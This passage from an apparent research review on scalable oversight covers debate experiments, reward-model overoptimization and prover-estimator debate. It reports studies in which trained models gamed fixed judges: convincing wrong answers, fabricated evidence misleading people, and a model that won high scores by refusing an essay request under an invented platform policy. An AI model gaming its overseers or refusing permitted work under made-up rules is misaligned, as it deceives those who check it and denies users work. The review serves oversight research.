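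The size of $t$ depends on the judge as well as on the debaters. With debaters of the same kind, the accuracy of Khan's model judge implies a $t$ of about 1.15, while the human judges' accuracy implies about 2.0. The logistic curve flattens near the top, so accuracy can level off while $t$ is still growing. An increase of 0.3 in $t$ adds five percentage points to an accuracy of 75% but less than three to an accuracy of 88%.

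#### Why the advantage might grow

Evidence is the most likely cause of the improvement in these experiments. The story usually contains more support for a true answer than for a false one, so being better at finding evidence helps an honest debater more than a liar. Khan's stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. The judge became much more accurate when debaters presented quotations without any argument. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue without verified quotations, because the liars could make things up more freely.

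This explanation fits the weaker results elsewhere. On a logic puzzle there is no hidden text to quote, and the judge can already see all the evidence. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right. They expect useful forms of debate to depend on evidence the judge can check, such as simulations or experimental data.

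#### Why it might stall or change sign

Better debaters stop improving the judge's accuracy once the remaining mistakes are the judge's own. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In eleven of them, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In those cases, a more skilled debater could perhaps have explained the flaw more clearly, but the flaw had already been found. Ambiguous questions also limit accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimate that ambiguity limited their judges to about 92.5%.

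A negative $t$ would mean that the judge does worse than chance. That could happen where the truth is counterintuitive. In 29% of the mistaken human debates, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's. It could also happen where the honest case takes thirty steps and the dishonest one only an appealing shortcut. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a related problem that she called obfuscated arguments, in which a debater builds an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but cannot show where. The judge would then have no reason to prefer either side, so $t$ might fall to zero without becoming negative. Greater capability could make such arguments easier to build, and the curve would then turn downwards even though both debaters had improved equally.

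As with the error detection rate, average accuracy can hide such weak spots. A judge who is right in 80% of debates overall may do little better than chance on the questions where lying is easiest.

#### Debaters that lie badly

We can infer only the sum $t + k(h-s)$ from accuracy, not each term separately. Two copies of one model should have equal skill, so that $h - s = 0$. But developers had tuned all these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues report that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers rewrote the prompts and chose more plausible wrong answers to reduce this effect, but any that remained makes $s$ smaller than $h$.

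If the true advantage is 0.8 and the reluctance to lie adds 0.3, the judge scores 75%. She would score 69% against a model with no such reluctance. If developers tune each new generation more thoroughly for honesty, her accuracy could rise even if $t$ did not. That rise would not show how well she could judge a deceptive model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models tuned only to be helpful, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

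Two results suggest that reluctance to lie is not the whole explanation. First, selecting arguments for persuasiveness increased the honest side's lead in debate, although it should have shrunk that lead by favoring arguments in which the model lied wholeheartedly. Khan and colleagues think selection had something like that effect in consultancy, where it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Second, the human debaters at New York University had no honesty tuning and were competing to deceive, yet their judges were still right 84% of the time.

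### How adversarial the debates were

A defender of the favourable curves can therefore reply that some debaters were already working against the judge when researchers measured these trends. One debater in every debate argued for a falsehood, Khan and colleagues selected many of the arguments for their effect on a model of the judge, and the people in the 2023 experiment had months to learn what persuaded their colleagues.

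The reply works against the careless version of the argument, which says that a determined liar is enough to make debate fail. The human debates are the best evidence against that, because those liars did plan around the judge. The reply works less well against the argument about a strategic model, because the experiments gave the judge several protections that such a model could take away.

The judge always knew that exactly one side was wrong. An engineer reviewing a code change doesn't know whether it is flawed, and if most changes are sound, she will reasonably start by trusting it. The experimenters also chose the questions and assigned the sides at random, so the liar could not wait for a question on which lying was easy. The honest human debater always wanted to win and gained from exposing the liar. If both debaters are copies of a strategic model, the one assigned the honest side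 may not want to win.

Best-of-N sampling is also a mild form of pressure. Suppose a misleading argument would always fool the judge, but the model produces it only once in a thousand attempts. The argument has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in sixteen samples, whereas training could teach the model to produce it every time. In Khan's experiments, the gains in persuasiveness levelled off after sixteen samples for GPT-4-Turbo, though a change in the sampling settings may have contributed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's Elo rating without making the judge noticeably more accurate, which they regard as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. However, this is a weak test of pressure on the judge because the debater model, rather than the judge, chose the arguments.

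Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note that, in the theory behind debate, supervision is expected to be accurate only once training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Prompted models have had no such training. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters missed their best strategies. Reading the transcripts would not settle this, because someone would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. They propose to "put more optimization pressure on debaters", so that the debaters learn to tell these better lies if they exist.

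### Whether a judge can do better than trust

Zvi Mowshowitz had objected that a weak judge could hardly do better than trust a model that was not deceptive, and he thought Kenton's experiment therefore sidestepped the real problem. Kenton replied that in theory a judge should be able to do better even then, because an honest model can be wrong and an opponent can reveal the mistake. This is the advantage debate is supposed to have over consultancy. Kenton thought Mowshowitz's claim was probably too strong, though he agreed that the results were mixed and limited by the absence of training. The group had started without training because that took fewer resources and would show which tasks and comparisons were worth training on later.

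The objection does not apply when the experimenter assigns the sides, because trusting a debater is then no better than guessing. It applies much better to the same paper's second analysis, which covers open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues analysed debates in the same way, labelling the debater who defended the model's own answer as the protagonist. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

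By the inequality in the previous section, checking the answers of an 88% accurate model beats approving them all only if the share of wrong answers the judge rejects is more than seven times the share of right answers she rejects. For a 71% accurate model, the ratio only has to exceed about two and a half.

Without an opponent, the judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected far more of the protagonist's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Overall accuracy was lower in debate than in consultancy on the questions with a hidden article, and about equal on the others for the strongest judge. Mowshowitz was right that trust was hard to beat on accuracy in this experiment. Kenton had a point too, because debate raised the error detection rate, which matters more if the verdicts will be used to train a model.

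### First attempts at training debaters

The AI developer Anthropic had by then tried the stronger test of training debaters to win. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes experiments on the hidden QuALITY stories with versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing its opponent's. The argument the judge preferred earned a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the losing argument received an equal penalty. Training made the debaters steadily more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling improved them further.

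The judge's accuracy on 500 unseen questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But that gain came from training the judge, which the researchers did at the same time, using the correct answers. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge trained with debates had learned something about evaluating them. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strength before the same judge, he saw no strong effect on accuracy. In terms of the model, a better judge increased $t$, but better debaters did not increase it noticeably. He suspected that the models of the time were too weak for the trend to appear.

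An early version of the experiment left the judge untrained. Debaters defending the wrong answer learned to begin by saying that the right answer might look correct at first glance, but that their own answer had better support in the text. The judge favored arguments that opened this way, whatever followed. The problem went away once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debaters, though they warned that such exploitation could return. Training the judge also depended on having questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan listed, as a possible next step, testing whether debate would still work if the models were already scheming.

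A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a positive trend with training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which again used hidden stories from QuALITY. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. They first trained the debater to imitate earlier debates. Then they had it argue against itself, write alternative speeches at each turn, and learn to favour those that left the judge more confident in its side.

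On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one trained only by imitation, a small but statistically significant difference. Consultants trained in a similar way persuaded the judge in about half of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Its accuracy did not fall, because it was less easily misled than Khan's judge.

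The trained debater beat the untrained one 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to a skill difference of about 1.55 in the logistic model. An extra four points of accuracy, at the average of 77%, require $t$ to rise by only about 0.23. The comparison is rough because Arnesen and colleagues counted a win over two debates in which the debaters swapped sides. Still, it suggests that most of what training added was useful to both sides and that about a seventh of it favoured the truth. A fairly small change in the judge or the task could cancel that margin.

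The gain came mainly from the judge seeing a case for each answer, rather than from debaters refuting each other. Arnesen and colleagues tested three kinds of consultancy to find its source. The judge scored 68% with a single consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, and 75% when it read both consultants' speeches side by side. Debate, where the speakers could also answer each other, reached 77%, but the judge was just as accurate when debates had no second round. The Elo comparison by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also used only opening statements, as did Radhakrishnan's training. Much of the evidence for the trend therefore concerns a judge comparing two opposed cases. It bears less on the claim that started this line of research, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

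Training still changed the debaters in a way that should encourage defenders of debate. By the end, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, judge the speeches. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so what they had learned worked on both. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that much of their new persuasiveness was specific to the judge they had trained against.

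## When a model is trained against a fixed judge

Ordinary training puts a model in much the same position as the consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained. A single judge supplies its reward, and nobody else points out its errors. If the judge never changes, thousands of training steps amount to a search for the judge's mistakes.

### How training finds a judge's errors

The search doesn't require the model to intend anything. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to one question, say eight, and the judge scores each. The training program compares each score with the average of the eight, then adjusts the model to make answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the judge approves five answers, four because they are right and one because she overlooks its mistake. Because the program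 uses only the scores, it reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each of the four right ones. The three answers whose mistakes she noticed become less likely.

Over many rounds, this changes the kind of mistake the model makes. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of these. Another 36% are clumsily wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of them. The remaining 4% are wrong but fluent and confident, and the judge accepts 95% of them. That is slightly higher than the rate for right answers, which sometimes include awkward but honest working. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

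| Rounds of training | Right | Clumsily wrong | Convincingly wrong | Judge accepts | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 65% | 73% |
| 1 | 83% | 11% | 6% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.1% | 8% | 90% | 6% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 5% |

Training makes the model much better for four rounds, after which the model slowly gets worse. During those four rounds, the judge's error detection rate collapses. She judges exactly as before, but the model no longer makes the errors she could catch. Her acceptance rate rises throughout training, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

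The late decline happens only because this judge prefers some wrong answers to right ones. If she accepted 85% of the convincing errors instead of 95%, right answers would eventually prevail. The share of errors she catches would still fall to 15%, because the remaining errors would be the ones she misses most often. Real training is more complicated and can also produce errors that the starting model never made.

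Optimization can exploit a flaw in scoring with little or no understanding of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an industry system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code, and kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference ratings. Engineers supplied some of the reference ratings, and a model tuned to match them supplied the rest. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose without any ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty guide. The system selected among prompts and did not train a model, but training against a fixed judge can favor outputs that exploit a scoring flaw in the same way.

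### A rise, then a fall

True quality also rises and then falls in real training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models (language models adapted to output a score) as judges. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then used the smaller models as judges in training and the large one to measure true quality.

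They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become and averages it over the trained model's outputs. For example, if training leaves only the outputs that the model used to produce one time in a thousand, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Gao and colleagues write its square root as $d$, and in the rest of this section $d$ stands for that distance, not for the error detection rate. They found that true reward follows

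$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when the judge picks the best of $N$ samples, and

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

in reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the judge's errors drag it down later.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-$N$ formula gives a true reward of 1.6 at $d = 2$ and a peak of 2.5 at $d = 5$. At $d = 10$ the true reward is back to zero, so the model is no better than it was before training, even though the judge's score has kept rising. The coefficients are not comparable between the best-of-$N$ and reinforcement learning formulas. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d \approx 7.4$.

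The distance also lets us compare the debate experiments. Best-of-$N$ selection has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so the sixteen samples that Khan and colleagues used correspond to $d \approx 1.4$, and the four that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used to $d \approx 0.8$. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, or $d \approx 3.2$, to test a formula they had chosen when they had seen results only up to 1,000. The formula Gao and colleagues tested describes reward models scoring answers to instructions and may not carry over to debates, but it suggests that selection had moved those debaters only a short distance, within the range where selection usually still helps.

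Larger judges were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was the same for judges of every size, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as they grew, so the true score peaked later and higher. A larger overseen model, however, did not exploit the judge more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same judge. The larger one started from a higher true score and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the judge overrated it by almost the same amount. They had expected the larger model to exploit the judge faster, and two sizes are too few to rule that out in general.

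#### Why true reward falls

Random error in the judge would not make true quality fall. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise, but true quality would keep rising. If quality and noise had equal variance, half of the gain in score would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers.

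Replacing the judge during training should reduce this damage. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a fresh judge $k$ times raises the final reward by $\beta d \ln k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. In the reinforcement-learning example, where one fixed judge leaves no gain at $d \approx 7.4$, four judges in succession would leave a gain of about 5.1. They had not tested this, and they expect the formula to fail if the steps become too short.

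A more recent result puts a ceiling on what any judge's feedback can deliver. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, let $M$ be the number of comparisons from which the judge learned, $K$ the permitted KL divergence ($d^2$ in the notation above), $\sigma$ the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, where true quality is normally distributed, the gain over the starting model is at most

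$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further training cannot raise true quality and may lower it. The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand to a million raises it by about 38%. The paper's experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

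Some training methods learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward.

None of these curves describes a model that manipulates its judge on purpose. Gao and colleagues say their models were not capable enough for such strategies, and they warn that the laws "may break down" once models are.

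### More approval without more correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the best-known test with people as judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for each answer, and another of the same size to write programs. The first model's reward came from a model of human verdicts, either on arguments from Khan's experiment or on ordinary chatbot answers. The second was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

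Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Training barely changed correctness in any of the three set-ups, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after it. Wen and colleagues measured error detection on the same problems before and after training, using only those the model got wrong both times. People's error detection rate fell from 59% to 35% with the reward from Khan's data, and from 70% to 52% on programs.

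Changes in the answers would explain this. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained model argued consistently and made up more believable evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people stopped reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. When models were rewarded for actual correctness, they improved at the task and misled people much less.

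Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the code behind these figures, which made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The judges were also weak. Before the model was trained, they got about 41 to 43% of the story questions wrong, where guessing would give 50%. The original study still illustrates what a model could learn from human approval, but it is poor evidence of how often models learn it in ordinary training.

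Later experiments used models as judges and problems with exact answers, which makes the effect easier to establish. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer primary-school word problems and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou then trained the model to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

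When Zhou froze the original judge and showed it only wrong answers, its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers had therefore become harder to reject, and the judge had not simply become more lenient. Typically these answers were shorter and tidier, and contained an arithmetic mistake. In a control run, Zhou based the reward on the answer key instead of the judge's verdict. The judge's pass rate then did not drift away from the actual accuracy, which rose by about 3 percentage points.

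Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy to 20% by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, so that training would have plenty of wrong answers to work on. The judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate model leaves less room for inflation. In a single run with written reasoning, a model started at 84% accuracy, and by the end the judge overrated it by only 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so high accuracy limited the inflation without making the judge good at finding errors.

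Hacking doesn't always happen, even when it is possible. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs under the same procedure showed clear inflation and two showed none.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) reported a similar pattern with separate judges that stayed frozen throughout. The overseen models had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and worked on the same kind of school problems. Wang tested twelve pairings of a model with a judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where it was recorded, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve. With the weakest judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. A strong judge accepted one answer that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of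 41.

Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger one gained about 5 points, so its lack of progress when trained against the judge was due to the judge's reward. The smaller one showed no detectable gain with either reward, so its flat accuracy may reflect its own limits.

### Whether a better judge holds out

Zhou's results make a better judge look like a less promising remedy than Gao's results suggest. Without any further training, other models re-judged the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to write. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers written before training and 77% of those written after it. Llama and Gemma models, from different developers, also accepted more of the later ones. A panel that accepted an answer only if three models from different families all accepted it still let through more than half. When Zhou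 used such a panel as the reward, the wrong answers more often fooled a fourth model that wasn't on the panel.

Wang also tested transfer and found less of it. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama model, but some that had fooled stronger judges also fooled it. This is consistent with weak judges making errors of their own and strong judges making errors that are hard for any judge to avoid.

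*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different improvement by comparing judges that gave a score immediately with judges that first wrote out their reasoning. The tasks were general instructions, such as requests for essays or advice, which have no answer key. As in Gao's design, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, provided the scores treated as correct, here on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match those scores. The judges that reasoned also learned from the larger model's written reasoning.

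Training against a judge without reasoning failed in the familiar way every time. The overseen models came to earn almost the maximum score from their judge, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell. A bigger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising too, slowly for some 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

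When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the most successful model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, it replied that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently in the more than one hundred outputs they inspected. Rewriting the large model's instructions to warn against such tricks didn't stop them from working.

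The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 90% in creative writing, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5. The two other overseen models scored lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

This matters for every favourable curve that uses a stronger model's scores as the measure of truth. By that measure, reasoning judges had solved the problem in this experiment. Only people reading the answers discovered that both the oversight and the measurement had failed.

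Tests of a judge before training also look unreliable. On a fixed set of answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with the large model slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet models trained against the two judges behaved completely differently.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's did work very well. In Zhou's experiments, the judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the solution. If the judge's own answer is independent, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so it can't accept more wrong answers than the number of problems it gets wrong itself. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem before seeing the model's answer, prevented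 the inflation altogether when used as the reward.

Having the judge commit to an answer first requires a judge that can do the task, and this one could solve 93% of the problems. On programming problems, the method helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion worse. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where the judge cannot produce the answer, and the method helps little on those tasks.

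### Capability gap or judge's quality

When a model is trained against a fixed judge, how much less reliable the judge becomes may depend on how far it is ahead of the model or behind it. Engels and colleagues model oversight so that only the difference between the judge's rating and the overseen model's rating affects who wins, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that the loss of reliability depends on the judge's own errors, and the skill of the model exploiting them matters little.

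Wang measured a judge's quality before training separately from the damage done during training. He measured quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. He measured damage as the share of the wrong answers initially rejected by the judge that it would accept later in training. A value of 0 means training has made no difference, and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The depth of the damage is the average over steps 101 to 150.

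Depth tended to be smaller when the judge was better. Across the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between depth and judge quality was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the judge's lead over the model was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance. If the gap account were right, the judge with the larger lead in each comparison should have held up at least as well as the other judge.

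| Overseen model and judge | Judge's lead | Steps until half fooled | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B model, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B model, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B model, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The lead is the difference between the judge's AUC and the model's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. In both comparisons, the performance of the judge with the larger lead declined sooner and further. In the first comparison, it declined 3.5 times as fast.

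Even so, Wang concludes that the data cannot formally separate the accounts. He had only two overseen models, so the lead is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, and the lead and the quality rise and fall together. Twelve pairings that share judges and models provide too little information to distinguish them. The interval for the difference between their correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

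Other results favour the judge account but don't settle the question. Gao's larger model did no more damage than the smaller one. Zhou used the same model as both judge and overseen model, so the two were equally capable, and training still fooled the judge. Liu's 8-billion-parameter Llama found outputs that deceived much stronger judges. A judge can therefore be fooled even when it is much more capable than the model, which rules out a simple version of the gap account in which only weak judges are at risk. These results don't show whether the damage gets worse when the judge is less capable than the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a weaker fixed judge failed sooner in their training without a critic, but both accounts predict this.

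Wang also cites contrary evidence. In a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps, and Wang accepts that results from two model sizes cannot rule out such a threshold. In work by Huang and colleagues, more accurate checkers of mathematical answers were still exploited during training, especially after fine-tuning. In Wang's own data, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. General capability is therefore at best a rough guide to how well a judge resists exploitation.

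### What each answer would mean

The gap account and the judge account can be written as special cases of one rule, in which the damage grows with $bm - aj$, where $m is the model's skill and $j$ is the judge's. In the gap account $a = b$, and in the judge account $b = 0$. The true value of $b$ may be between 0 and $a$.

| Change | Damage if the gap decides | Damage if the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
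| Model improves, judge stays the same | Grows | Stays the same |
| Both improve equally | Stays the same | Shrinks |

If how easily a model can exploit a judge depends on the capability gap between them, the strong version of the argument holds under training pressure for any fixed judge, and developers would have to improve their judges as fast as their models to keep oversight from getting worse. Oversight could still improve with capability under training if exploitability depends on the judge alone. Each new generation of judges would then be harder to exploit, whatever model they supervised, and developers could measure progress on the judge alone.

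The judge account also changes the reason for worry. The third premise of the argument is that a model turns its added skill against the judge. Wang's smallest model solved a third of its school problems and had no strategy, yet it found nearly every weakness of the weaker judges. During training, the optimization procedure searches for these weaknesses, so even an incapable model can exploit them. A strategic model would need skill of its own, because it might get only one attempt, and these experiments do not measure that skill.

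The evidence is mixed on the weak version, which says that curves from milder conditions carry no information about harder ones. Wang measured AUC before any training, on answers from models that had learned nothing about the judge, and it predicted the depth of the later damage fairly well. It also ranked three held-out judges correctly, though chance alone would do that one time in six. So a measurement from honest assistance can carry some information about what happens under training pressure. With the reasoning judges in Liu's experiment, however, agreement before training did not predict what the overseen model would learn.

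### What small models and school mathematics leave open

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models far smaller than current assistants. Wang tested only one judge with fewer parameters than the model it oversaw, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. He found no sign of a gap effect there. But the comparison judge already accepted almost every wrong answer by the end, so a larger effect could not have shown up, and the smaller judge came from a different model family. The test of the two accounts therefore includes almost no evidence on judges clearly less capable than the model, which is the case scalable oversight is about.

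School mathematics also limits the kinds of errors a model can make. Each problem has a short solution and one correct answer, so a judge who redoes the calculation will catch a mistake. In a long code change or a research plan, a capable model might make errors that no small model would produce and no single check would expose. In that case, $b$ could be close to zero for models that solve a third of their school problems and well above zero for models that understand the judge's methods better than the judge does.

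The length of training matters too. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and most of the damage appeared early. Liu's models needed at least 700 steps before their scores with the large model rose sharply. The tasks and judges were too different to compare these numbers directly, but the refusal trick would not have appeared if Liu's runs had stopped at step 250.

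## When a trained critic opposes the model

When a model trains against a fixed judge, no one is rewarded for pointing out the model's errors. Debate training gives that job to a second model, which gains whatever reward the first one loses. Greater capability should then help the critic expose errors as much as it helps the first model hide them, so a judge who never improves might still keep up. This is the most direct reply to the argument as it applies to training pressure, and in August 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment that supports it.

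### Why refuting might be easier than lying

Debate depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues illustrate how debate works with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess one small fact about passports. A full comparison would branch into hundreds of considerations, but the debate follows one path through them because at each step a debater picks the reply that most damages the other side's case.

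Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim is true, two debaters who play as well as possible will both tell the truth, and that ordinary training will lead them to this strategy and keep them there. But their PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which hides a difficulty.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of the protocol with people as debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix various problems they found, but had no fix for the obfuscated arguments mentioned earlier, in which a fatal error is very hard to locate.

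Prime numbers again provide the standard example. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose the judge cannot follow the test. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but can only guess which. If Alice divides the interval he picks into ten, and then repeats this once more, Bob has about one chance in a thousand of ending up with the interval that contains the factor.

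Making both debaters more capable doesn't obviously help. A more capable Alice can use a longer number, which takes her little extra effort but makes Bob's search far harder.

One solution is to forbid debaters from zooming in on part of the argument. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater who argues for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time. The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument. For the code change to the login service, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so that every plausible objection already has an answer.

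### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that still zooms in but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It has the following steps.

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
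3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can check.

In each round, if Alice correctly predicts the direction in which Bob's estimates are inconsistent, she earns a reward proportional to the size of the inconsistency, and Bob loses the same amount.

In the prime-number example, Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. The interval Alice picks probably contains no factor, in which case Bob's estimate was off by 10 percentage points. After the next division, Bob gives each smaller interval a 1% chance, and the error shrinks to one point. Alice can't exploit Bob's error because she can't locate it either.

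The protocol increases the rewards each round to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who calls every claim improbable. If Bob assigns a low probability to a true claim, he must either keep giving low estimates until a person checks the last claim, or return to honest estimates at some point before then and contradict himself. In both cases, Alice gains more from the final discrepancy than she lost earlier.

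#### What the theorem says

The protection works only if small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be flawed at once to overturn the majority, so the conclusion fails with probability at most $4\varepsilon$, and $\rho = 4$. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has $\rho = 10$, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the result.

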